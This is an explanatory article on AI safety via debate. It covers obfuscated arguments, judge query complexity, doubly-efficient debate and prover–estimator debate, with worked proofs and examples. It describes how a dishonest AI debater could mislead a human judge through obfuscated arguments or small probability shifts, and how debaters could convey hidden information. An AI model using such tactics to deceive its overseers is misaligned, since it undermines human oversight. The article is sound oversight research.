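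This works only for problems where Bob can prepare a puzzle along with its solution, and the puzzle must look just like the ones that come up in the debate. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody can feasibly reverse, even producing one solved example is hard. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know." One of the team agreed that this would count against Alice only if Bob's puzzle were about as hard as the question in the debate, but the team did not know how to state that condition in a useful way.

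Rejecting true arguments is the safer of the two failures. Barnes said that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can preserve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss of completeness in prover–estimator debate. Their protocol rejects arguments that small errors could overturn, including true ones, because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false.

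The downside of this choice depends on how many true answers have only long, fragile arguments behind them. Barnes thought examples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's about unsupervised translation. But she acknowledged that such cases might be rare. She also thought that the honest players in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built sturdier arguments from several independent lines of evidence.

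Every later protocol needs a rule for which debater has the burden of proof when nobody can find a flaw. Doubly-efficient debate requires the debater making a claim to write out the whole argument for it, while prover–estimator debate requires that debater to show where the opponent's probabilities are wrong.

### Three kinds of cost

Debate requires some reading from the judge and some computation from each debater, and obfuscation makes these amounts of work very unequal. In the RSA-2048 example, the judge follows 309 choices and does one division, and the dishonest debater writes down 309 short lists of intervals, while the honest debater has to factor the number.

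The judge's share can be even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits), from the question or the debate, that a judge has to look at to decide the question correctly.

Suppose that a computation of m simple operations gives the answer. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes about log₂ m bits to identify one operation among m. The judge then looks up three more bits, which are the result Alice wrote for that operation and its two inputs, for a total of about log₂ m + 3 bits.

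Some problems that debate can decide would take far too many operations to write out. For these, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out every step of the procedure the judge would use to decide that debate, and Bob points to an error in those steps. The procedure always has a manageable length, so the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the question. The problems that debates of manageable length can decide are exactly those that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n.

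*Debate is efficient with your time* gives a figure of about 20 bits for a question one million bits long. This is at the low end, since log₂ of a million is about 20. If the judge's procedure took a trillion steps, the same formula would still give only about 43 bits. A judge can't do much better than log₂ n bits for a question of n bits. A judge who looks at ℓ bits one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier ones, could have looked at no more than 2^ℓ different places across all possible outcomes. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits, ℓ must therefore be at least log₂ n. A judge who chooses at random and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time can save at most about three bits.

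Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how a simple two-stage debate can reduce the work of explaining a solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only it can follow, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. A full explanation would take a million steps. In the debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice explains only that step. Bob then picks one line of the explanation for the judge to check. Alice writes 2,000 steps in total instead of a million.

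This saving depends on Bob knowing which of the 1,000 steps to dispute. But the model may be unable to answer some steps, and Alice can fill those in with confident guesses. If one guess is wrong and neither debater can tell which, the judge still has to check only one step, but Bob has to work through the explanations of all 1,000 to find the error. That brings his work back to a million steps.

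## Doubly-efficient debate

Bob could always find the flaw if Alice had to write out every step of her argument and he could check each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol, which they released in November 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They call it doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, while the 2018 theorem limited only the judge's work.

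### Naming one wrong line

The protocol applies to questions that come with a program, a fixed list of instructions that ends in yes or no. The instructions can be in ordinary language and can call for human judgement. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis on the rest. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so the program asks the human-judgement oracle. Each question to the oracle counts as one step, and T is the total number of steps.

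In the simplest version, everyone would answer a given question the same way. Alice claims that the program outputs yes, and Bob disputes this. Alice writes out the result of every step, predicting a person's answer wherever a step needs human judgement. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it depends on, and checks it by asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

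Suppose the true answer is no. If every line followed correctly from the lines above it, Alice's record would match a real run of the program and end in no. It ends in yes, so at least one line doesn't follow. Bob can find one by running the program himself and looking for the first line where his record differs from Alice's. That line doesn't follow, because all the lines above it match. If the true answer is yes and Alice has been honest, every line is correct, so it doesn't matter which one Bob names.

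Bob therefore has to run the program only once and never has to guess which branch to follow. Alice's greater computing power doesn't help her, because however long she plans her lie, she still has to fill in T lines, and one of them will be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a formal guarantee that telling the truth is easier than lying, which was only a hope in the 2018 proposal.

Take N = 136,117,223,861, the product of two primes, and the program that divides N by every number from 2 to a million. To claim that N is prime in this protocol, Alice has to write about a million lines, each recording that a number doesn't divide N. Bob does the same divisions, finds that 104,729 does divide N, and names that line, which the judge checks with one division. In recursive debate, Bob had to do just as much work to find the factor, but Alice needed only six rounds of ten short claims.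 With RSA-2048, she would need more than 10^300 lines in the new protocol, so she can't make the argument at all.

The judge must be able to look up single lines in a record that may be too long to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as part of cross-examination, along with questioning fresh copies of a debater. They also give a version without cross-examination, which applies the halving method from 2018 to the complete state of the program. In this version, the honest debater still runs the program about once, but the judge has to read a full description of the program's memory in each round.

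### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as coming from a randomly chosen person, so the program's result also depends on chance. Alice claims that the program returns yes at least two-thirds of the time, and the theorem covers questions for which the true probability of yes is either above two-thirds or below one-third.

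The debaters go through the program one step at a time, as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer to this step is yes, given the record so far.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other, which has not seen the debate, for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer goes into the record as yes. Otherwise, it goes in as no.
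4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call aborting.

For example, suppose Alice puts the probability that people would call a study flawed at 75%, and the copies supply 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the record shows the study as flawed.

If Bob never aborts, the last line of the record decides the debate. If he aborts, the judge asks many people the question at that step and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the two differ by more than a fixed tolerance; otherwise Alice wins.

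If Alice drew the answers alone, she could cheat by recording whichever answer suited her for every doubtful study, and no single entry would look wrong. Using two numbers prevents this because the fractional part of their sum is random as long as at least one of them is truly random, whatever the other is. The numbers have to come from fresh copies because a copy that had seen the opponent's number could choose its own to cancel it out.

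Honest debaters also estimate probabilities by sampling, but from their own predictions of what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the error margins in terms of a number d. Honest Alice's probability and the judge's estimate will almost always both be within 1/(8d) of the truth, so they differ by less than the judge's tolerance of 1/(4d), and a baseless abort fails. Honest Bob aborts when Alice's probability is at least 1/(2d) away from his own estimate. Since his estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the truth, she must be off by at least 3/(8d). The judge's estimate will then differ from her probability by at least 1/(4d), so a justified abort succeeds.

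### Keeping small errors small

These margins let Alice shift every probability by almost 3/(8d) in her favour without giving Bob a reason to abort. In a long program, such shifts could add up and change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in people's answers changes the program's result by less than K times as much.

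More exactly, let O be the oracle with people's real answers and O′ any other oracle. Write M^O(x) for the result of program M on input x when O answers its questions, with 1 standing for yes. Then for every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max over questions z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Suppose a program puts a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people who would all say no, and each person has a one in a thousand chance of saying yes by mistake. If the program picks one of the answers at random and reports it, the mistakes raise its chance of reporting yes from 0% to 0.1%, so K is about 1. If it reports whether the number of yeses is odd, they raise the chance of yes from 0% to about 43%, so K is over 400. K can be as large as the number of steps the program takes.

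Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar comparison to defend the condition. They argue that asking for a result that a single mistake can flip is almost meaningless, even with real answers from everyone. This is convincing for surveys. But the condition also excludes a more ordinary program that asks people to approve each of 1,000 steps in a proof and reports yes only if they approve all of them. If people wrongly reject a correct step once in a thousand times, the program accepts a correct proof only about 37% of the time. When nearly everyone agrees about each step, the researcher can fix this by having the program take a majority vote of several people on each step, but this doesn't help when people are really divided.

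In the proof, Bob's threat to abort keeps each of Alice's probabilities within 1/d of its true value. The debate is then equivalent to a real run of the program with slightly different probabilities for the human answers, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the result to K/d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, so the effect is at most 1/150.

An honest debater defending a true claim wins at least three-fifths of the time, and a debater defending a false claim against an honest opponent wins at most two-fifths of the time. The two-fifths limit is the sum of a one-third chance that the program wrongly ends in yes, 1/150 for Alice's small shifts, and 6/100 for samples that mislead Bob or the judge.

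Holland and colleagues studied how debaters could use the remaining room to convey hidden information, and proposed that Bob could also challenge Alice if her probabilities lean in one direction on average over her last W steps. The smallest average shift he can detect this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so he can eventually catch a debater who leans slightly at every step. The judge has to sample answers for all W steps instead of one.

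The original team also wrote the main proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for this code, the check covers whether the right debater wins and counts only questions to the oracle as running time. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it doesn't test the method of combining two numbers. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step."

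### Who does how much work

The table shows how the work grows in each version, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the program, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of one question to a person.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees, judge reads the whole debate | T log T | S log T | fixed number |
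| Everyone agrees, judge reads selected lines | T log T | l log T | fixed number |
| People disagree | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

When everyone agrees, the honest debater spends only slightly more time than answering the question without a debate would take. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in memory. When people disagree, the honest debater also has to estimate the probability at every step accurately enough that all T estimates are likely to be good.

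In every version, the number of questions people are asked doesn't depend on T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the questions the judge asks, because the debaters predict people's answers instead of asking for them. If K is fixed, developers could train on programs of any length without using more human labour per debate. If K grows with the length of the program, the savings disappear once K reaches about the square root of T, because asking people about every step would then take no more questions than the debate.

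The same results hold when the question comes without a program. Someone might ask whether caffeine helps students learn and leave the AI system to decide how to find out. Alice then proposes a plan and a written justification for it, which complexity theorists would call a witness. The program consists of checking each step of the justification and then carrying out the plan. The time limit on the honest debater starts once she has the plan, so the theorem doesn't cover the time she spends devising it.

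People take part in these debates only during training. Once the system is in use, the two debaters still play the game, but nobody judges it. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. In the 2018 proposal, a trained system could answer without a debate.

### Twenty million judgements

The judge asks people a fixed but very large number of questions. When Bob aborts, the judge draws 192 · d² · log 100 samples, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, human judgements on a single step. At one minute each, these would take a full-time worker about 166 years.

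Asking people about every step would take at most T questions. For K = 1, the debate therefore saves human labour only if the program has more than about 20 million steps that call for human judgement. For K = 10, the threshold is about 2 billion. The guarantee also leaves a large chance of error in each debate, and reducing it to about 1% by majority vote would take about 130 debates.

The judge needs so many samples because the tolerance is small, at 1/600 (a sixth of a percentage point) for K = 1. If Alice says that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study, she loses if the judge's sample shows 74.8%. The honest debaters must predict the share of yes answers even more precisely, to within a twelfth of a percentage point. For a program with 1,000 steps, the paper's method has each of them draw about 50 million simulated answers per step. More samples would not help a system whose idea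 of human opinion is slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring this precision may assume too much of AI systems, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

These constants are convenient for the proof but not required. The same argument works with d = 20, which reduces the judge's sample to about 354,000. An honest debater then still wins a true claim 59% of the time, and a dishonest one wins a false claim at most 44% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, would reduce the sample to about 59,000, which is still far more than a developer would pay for in one debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that the constants in the Lean version differ, and that readers in doubt should trust those.

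The judge consults people only if Bob aborts, but Bob has a reason to abort whenever he is losing. If the record is about to end in yes, he will lose unless he aborts, and aborting gives him up to a one in fifty chance of winning because the judge's sample is misleading. A system trained to win would learn to do this, so these consultations may not be rare.

In practice, developers would probably ask a few people about each disputed step and let the errors average out over many debates. The theorem doesn't cover this, but it gives some reason to expect that longer arguments wouldn't require more people. The version of the theorem that assumes everyone agrees requires only one question, and is probably a better guide for steps with clear answers, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in a study.

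### Arguments too long to write

The protocol requires that the debaters be able to write the whole argument in steps that people could judge, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "a key requirement, and limitation." Someone with enough time could check such an argument without a debate, and the protocol reduces the checking to one step.

Such savings could still be valuable. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't realise what a few key phrases did. A careful lawyer could have found those phrases by reading every line. In a debate, if Bob knew the law as well as Moses did, he would point to the phrase, and the judge would read only that. The judge would save less time if the phrase were dangerous only in combination with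 provisions throughout the law, because the question to the judge would have to include all of them.

The team uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some computations may have no human-checkable version. Under this widely held conjecture, a simple standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a version of the AI system's reasoning in steps that a person could follow should be only polynomially longer than the original.

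This argument doesn't establish everything the protocol needs. A person could check every multiplication inside a neural network and confirm what answer it gives without learning whether that answer is right. The team also concedes a weaker form of the objection, which is that a polynomial can be as large as n^100, where n is the length of the question. For a question ten characters long, that is 10^100 steps, more than any AI system could write out.

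A more realistic case is a model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. It may need only a few steps to apply the rule, while a justification that people could check might be as long as the data. Doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to write out that whole justification. Barnes regarded this kind of knowledge as the deeper problem for debate, and the protocol doesn't address it.

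The protocol can therefore settle roughly the questions that one complete written argument can settle, which is where Barnes and Christiano thought in 2020 that a judge could still trust debate. Unlike Barnes and Christiano, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge can settle these questions while reading very little. But the protocol doesn't cover the much larger class of problems that made the 2018 theorem attractive, including those whose full arguments are exponentially long. In their ICML slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

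### Bringing recursion back

In the 2024 post, the team tried to use the AI system's short argument as a guide to the long human one. They added a second oracle to the model to represent what the debaters know. It agrees with the human oracle on every question that people can answer, answers some that they can't, and otherwise returns "I don't know". The team assumed that a known program can break any question to this oracle into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

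This model covers the two-stage debate, in which Alice explains only the step that Bob disputes. Adding levels saves more work. If each step at one level takes 1,000 steps to explain at the next, Alice writes 3,000 lines in a three-level debate, compared with a billion in the full human version.

Obfuscated arguments become a problem again once there are two levels. In the original protocol, Bob could check every line because the model assumes he can predict every human answer. With the second oracle, the honest entry for a step may be "I don't know", and if Alice guesses instead, Bob must again work through every explanation.

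The original protocol avoids obfuscation because it has only one level and its debaters know the answer at every step. Writing out every step would not be enough to prevent obfuscation if some steps required judgements that neither debater could predict.

The team tried to make recursion work by letting Bob test Alice with puzzles he has secretly solved. In one general method they considered for making such puzzles, Bob picks a question and a possible solution at random. If the solution fails, he asks the opposite question, which it does solve. For example, he might draw a route between two towns on a map and ask whether there is a route between them of at most ten miles. If his own route is longer than that, he asks instead whether there is a route longer than ten miles that never passes through the same place twice. Computers find shortest routes easily, but nobody knows a fast way to find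 long routes of this kind on every map, so this method would penalise an honest Alice for failing to find them.

The team didn't know which questions a recursive debate with such puzzles could settle. They suggested it might help to consider only the kinds of problems that come up in a model's training data, and asked readers for better counterexamples. In a comment on the post, a team member said they already had a different protocol "with better properties". A year later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover–estimator debate, which uses recursion but no longer requires Bob to say which subclaim is wrong.

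## Prover–estimator debate

In the debate about the two pipes, Barnes could think of three places where the mistake might be, but the rules required her to attack a single claim. In prover–estimator debate, she could assign each place about a one in three chance of containing the mistake. Her opponent would then gain points only by knowing more than she did about where it was.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posted the prover–estimator debate protocol in June 2025. A corrected version from July 2026, with three more authors, changed the main theorem's formulas and the condition it places on arguments, so summaries from 2025 no longer match the theorem.

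Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities for the subclaims. Alice then chooses which subclaim the debate pursues, a choice Bob made in earlier recursive debates. Her choice earns her points only if she can tell whether Bob's probability for that subclaim is too high or too low.

### The rules

The developers fix two numbers in advance. One is the number of rounds, d. The other is ρ, the largest factor by which errors about the subclaims may grow when they combine into an error about the claim they support. A debate goes as follows:

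1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random source draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice receives a small first payment if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and she breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and the random source draws an answer to it. Bob can take the answers already drawn into account.
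4. The agreed combination rule turns the drawn answers into a yes or no for the current claim. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this compares with the probability she criticised.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. After d rounds, Alice again says whether Bob's latest probability is too low or too high, and the judge decides the remaining claim.

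For example, suppose Bob has put the current claim at 40% and Alice says this is too low. If the drawn answers combine to yes, she gains 0.6 times the round's stake. If they combine to no, she loses 0.4 times the stake. When Bob's new probabilities also make the claim 40% likely, she breaks even on average. When they make it 70% likely, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average, because Bob has contradicted himself in the direction she predicted.

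Alice has to name the direction before she sees the new probabilities. The drawn answers are random, so they rarely match exactly what Bob said earlier, and rewarding her for any mismatch would reward luck.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in every round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the first payment is 1/256 of a point, the rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's verdict has a stake of one full point. In symbols, Alice's reward is

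ρ^−k · a · (m − p),

where k is the number of rounds left, counting the current one, and is 0 for the judge's verdict. Bob's earlier probability is p, and m is 1 if the answer comes out as yes and 0 if it comes out as no. The factor a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

A person takes part only in the last step. If the judge needs to see a piece of Alice's argument, a fresh copy of Alice supplies it, as in cross-examination.

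### One bad interval in ten

Suppose again that N = 136,117,223,861 and that neither debater has time to search for its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that it isn't, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%. The random source therefore always draws "no", and Alice doesn't get the first payment.

Alice says that 0% is too low and, as before, claims that none of ten intervals contains a divisor. Bob believes that exactly one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he gives each a 10% chance of being false. If he treated the claims as independent, all ten would come out true about 35% of the time, which would contradict his 0% and earn Alice points. He avoids this by basing each estimate on the answers already drawn. He gives the first claim a 1/10 chance of being false, the second a 1/9 chance if the first came out true, and so on. If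 the first nine all come out true, he gives the tenth a 100% chance of being false. Exactly one claim then comes out false in every draw, which agrees with his 0%.

Alice now picks an interval. She doesn't know where the divisor is either, so nine times out of ten she picks a true claim. Bob has called it 90% likely, so he is wrong by 1/10. Alice splits the interval into ten smaller ones. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them contains the divisor, so he gives each a 1% chance. If Alice again picks a true claim, he is now wrong by 1/100.

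After six rounds, only one number remains. Bob says there is a one in a million chance that it divides N, and the judge finds that it doesn't. Alice has said that Bob's probability was too low, so she earns a millionth of a point. Her average over many such debates would be even lower, because about once in a million debates the last number would divide N and she would lose almost a full point. With ρ = 4 and six rounds, an honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument would earn 1/16,384 of a point, about sixty times what Alice earned here.

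Alice won this argument 999,999 times out of a million in the older recursive debate, but in prover–estimator debate her lie gains her almost nothing, even though Bob knows no more. With q subclaims per step, Bob's error is 1/q after the first choice, 1/q² after the second, and so on down the tree.

This example is easy for Bob because he can see how the risk spreads over the intervals. In other arguments, Alice may have hunches about which subclaims are weak, and Bob has to choose probabilities that leave her nothing to gain from any of those hunches.

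### What an honest prover earns

The completeness half of the theorem covers questions on which Alice's argument meets two conditions, provability and stability. Provability requires Alice to have a single strategy that correctly answers the question, every subclaim in her decomposition and the simple claims at the bottom. In the corrected version, stability means that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the drawn answers give the wrong result for the main claim with probability at most ρε.

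An honest Alice says "too low" about every true claim and "too high" about every false one, even when Bob's probability is exactly right and doing so earns her nothing. She then pursues the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

Suppose ρ is 4, there are three rounds, and Alice defends a true claim that Bob gives a 20% probability, so his error is 0.8. If he gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims in the first round, they imply that the claim is true. That contradicts his 20%, and Alice gains 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0125 points.

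Bob can instead stay consistent by choosing subclaim probabilities that still imply 20% for the main claim. Because the argument is stable, at least one of those probabilities must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.2 or more, and Alice picks that subclaim. If Bob switches to the truth in the second round, he loses at least 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125 points. If he waits until the third round, his error is still at least 0.05 and the stake is 1/4, so he loses at least 0.0125 points. If he never switches, he loses at least 0.0125 × 1 points when the judge rules.

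Bob therefore loses at least 0.0125 points by lying, whenever the lie ends. The lie gained him about 0.003 points, a quarter of that minimum loss, by reducing Alice's first reward to a fifth of 1/256. The stakes grow by a factor of exactly ρ per round because a hidden error can shrink by at most that factor per round.

In general, a first estimate that is off by e gains Bob e/ρ^(d+1) and costs him at least e/ρ^d. The proof adds up the rounds for any mixture of lying and owning up, and the intermediate terms cancel. Bob does best against an honest Alice by telling the truth. This gives the first bound:

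An honest Alice's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

This average is over the random draws within a single question, and the bound holds no matter how much computing power Bob has. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction γ of questions, the bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

When Alice has a true answer but no stable argument, she has no such protection. She can avoid losses by saying "about right" in every round, which leaves her only the first payoff. Bob can then reduce that to zero by giving her answer a probability of 0%, and she has no argument that would reliably cause him a loss for doing so.

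### Probabilities that pass for the truth

The soundness half of the proof must show that Bob can always find suitable probabilities, even for subclaims that neither debater can answer. It uses an idea about prediction that was originally unrelated to debate.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, asked what it means for a program to assign a particular patient a 70% chance of living another five years. The patient either does or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the case to count how often it happens. They proposed judging the program by whether tests can tell outcomes drawn from its probabilities apart from real ones. Suppose a medical board receives patient files, some with the real outcome and others with an outcome drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if every test the board can run returns "yes" about equally often on both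 kinds of file, with a difference of at most ε.

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no feasible test can tell them apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is wrong about all of them, but nobody with limited computing power could show it. The same is true of Bob's estimates when he gives each of ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the divisor.

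In a harder version of the test, the board also sees the program's prediction for each file. Dwork and colleagues proved that passing this version amounts to being well calibrated within every group of patients that a simple rule can pick out. For example, if the program gives a 30% chance of survival to some of the smokers over sixty, about 30% of those patients must survive. They also proved that if each test is a circuit (a fixed sequence of simple operations) of size s, some program of size O(s/ε²) passes them all, however complicated the process behind the real outcomes is.

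In prover–estimator debate, Alice corresponds to the medical board and Bob's probabilities correspond to the program. The tests are the choices Alice can make during a debate, such as which subclaim to pursue and whether to call a probability too high. The size of the program doesn't depend on how hard the truth is to find, so Alice can't overwhelm Bob by choosing harder subclaims.

### Why lying earns nothing

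The proof fixes a strategy for Alice and gives Bob probabilities that pass all her tests with a small margin δ. It then bounds her reward in each round in two steps.

The prover's reward in a round depends on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. The first step replaces these answers with the true answers to the subclaims. This changes her average reward by less than δ, because otherwise the reward could be used to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth.

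Once the answers are true, the combination rule returns the true answer to the current claim. Alice's reward then depends only on whether she correctly called the direction of Bob's error in the previous round. But the probabilities Bob gave in that round also pass her tests, so her calls, which Brown-Cohen and Irving describe as no better than coin flips, earn her less than δ on average too. In total, she earns less than 2δ in each round.

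That leaves the first payment. The answer drawn from Bob's first probability agrees with Alice's answer about as often as the true answer does. Her average first payment is therefore about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she gets right. Adding up the rounds and choosing δ small enough gives the second bound:

Alice's average payoff < (the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

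The developers can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires a larger Bob. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who always tells the truth and has arguments to support it earns at least 0.0039 points per debate. If she is right on only 80% of questions, a good Bob can limit her to about 0.0031 plus η.

This half of the theorem places no condition on Alice's argument. Bob can hold her to this limit even if the argument is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the stability assumption as required "for usefulness, but not for safety." If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the debate fails to reward her, but it still doesn't reward lies.

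Together, the two bounds also let developers check how training went. If Alice's average payoff is close to 1/ρ^(d+1), she must be answering nearly all questions correctly. If it stays well below that, either she is often wrong or she lacks good arguments for what she knows. The check works only if Bob plays nearly as well as he could, because if he played badly, a lying Alice could also earn a high payoff.

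### Building the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's probabilities with online gradient descent, a standard method for improving an estimate in small steps when an adversary chooses the objection at each step.

There are 2^q possible combinations of yes and no answers to q subclaims, and Bob starts by treating them all as equally likely. The method then looks for a strategy that lets Alice distinguish his probabilities from the true answers with an advantage of at least δ, averaged over all questions. If it finds one, it shifts his probabilities slightly to reduce her advantage and adjusts them so that they still add up to one. It repeats this until no such strategy remains. A known bound on online gradient descent limits the number of corrections to a constant multiple of 2^q/δ², however hard the subclaims are.

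To answer a new question, the finished Bob starts from equal probabilities and replays the list of corrections. For each one, he runs copies of Alice to see how she would play, and then applies the shift in the direction on his list. He consults Alice many times but never has to work out the answer to a subclaim. The proof gives his size as

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question and each operation may be a call to a copy of Alice. This is the sense in which Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than his opponent. It also shows why he needs to know what Alice knows. A Bob without access to her abilities couldn't anticipate which errors she would notice.

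The most troublesome factor is 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, each correction adjusts all 2^q probabilities, and writing out the full distribution adds another factor of 2^q. With three subclaims per step, the combined factor is 512. With nine, it is about 134 million, which is more than the 43 million claims at the bottom of a tree with nine subclaims per step and eight levels. The theorem is therefore useful only if the number of subclaims stays small and doesn't grow with the length of the question. Another method would remove one factor of 2^q, but the computation it needs grows with the number of weights in Alice's neural network, which would number in the billions for a large model.

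The factor 1/η² also matters. For the two bounds to separate honest provers from dishonest ones, η has to be smaller than the 1/ρ^(d+1) that an honest Alice earns. If η is a tenth of that payoff, with ρ = 4 and three rounds, 1/η² is about 6.6 million, and it grows with depth as ρ^(2d). Searching the whole tree takes about q^d steps, so in deep enough debates the Bob in the proof takes fewer steps than a full search only if ρ is smaller than the square root of q. With nine subclaims per step, ρ would have to be below 3.

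These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and a good estimator may need much less compute in practice. In the intervals example, Bob only has to divide by ten. Still, the figures show that the theorem compares how compute requirements grow for very large problems, so it can't be used to estimate a practical training budget.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build this way

Developers can't carry out this construction because each step requires knowing whether a given way of playing distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth, and in which direction. Finding that out requires the true answers to the subclaims, which take exponential computation to find and are what an obfuscated argument hides. The finished Bob can work without those answers only because his list of corrections already contains everything he needs from them.

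The proof therefore guarantees that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it gives no feasible way to find him. Developers would have to hope that training finds him or someone similar. There is some reason to hope so, because if Alice can tell where Bob's probabilities are wrong, she takes points from him, and training pushes him to correct them. This resembles the process in the proof, with the judge's verdicts in place of the true answers. But the theorem doesn't cover training, which might still find it very hard to produce a suitable Bob.

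In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked whether she thought the mere existence of a small Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes replied that her main point was instead that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original write-up of obfuscated arguments.

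The two bounds support her point, since they give no guarantee for an honest Alice whose only argument is long and fragile, as the honest debaters' arguments often were in 2020.

### Right on average

The soundness bound is an average over many questions, because Bob's probabilities pass Alice's tests only on average and can be far off on any single question.

Suppose there are 100 questions that neither debater can tell apart, and the right answer is yes for 30 of them. Bob puts each one at 30%. If Alice answers yes to all of them, the random source matches her answer 30% of the time, and she earns 0.3/ρ^(d+1) per question on average. This average is the same for the 30 questions she got right and the 70 she got wrong, so the payoff from one debate is very weak evidence of whether her answer was correct. But if she answers no to all 100, her average rises to 0.7/ρ^(d+1), so training pushes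 her towards the answer that is more often right.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the number N. If Alice always pursues the last interval, she never reaches the divisor of N, and she earns her millionth of a point every time someone asks about N. Bob's losses on N balance out only over many other numbers, including some whose divisor is in the last interval.

This is enough for training, where developers care about the average over a very large number of debates, but it is much less useful for checking one important answer, such as whether a particular drug is safe. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the guarantee holds for each question separately.

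Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the payoffs are a noisy signal. They estimate that developers would need on the order of ρ^d debates to see a useful difference between honest and dishonest play, compared with q^d when Bob challenges subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per step (q = 10), six rounds (d = 6) and ρ = 4, that is about 4,000 debates instead of a million.

They believed that a guarantee on average was the best this kind of protocol could offer, but left the proof as an open question. Three months later, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of problems and has a guarantee that holds for every question.

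### Alice commits first

The soundness half has a second limit, which is that it assumes Bob's strategy is chosen after Alice's. For every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob who holds her to the bound, but the proof builds that Bob out of copies of her. If she changes how she plays, she may notice errors she missed before, and Bob then needs new probabilities.

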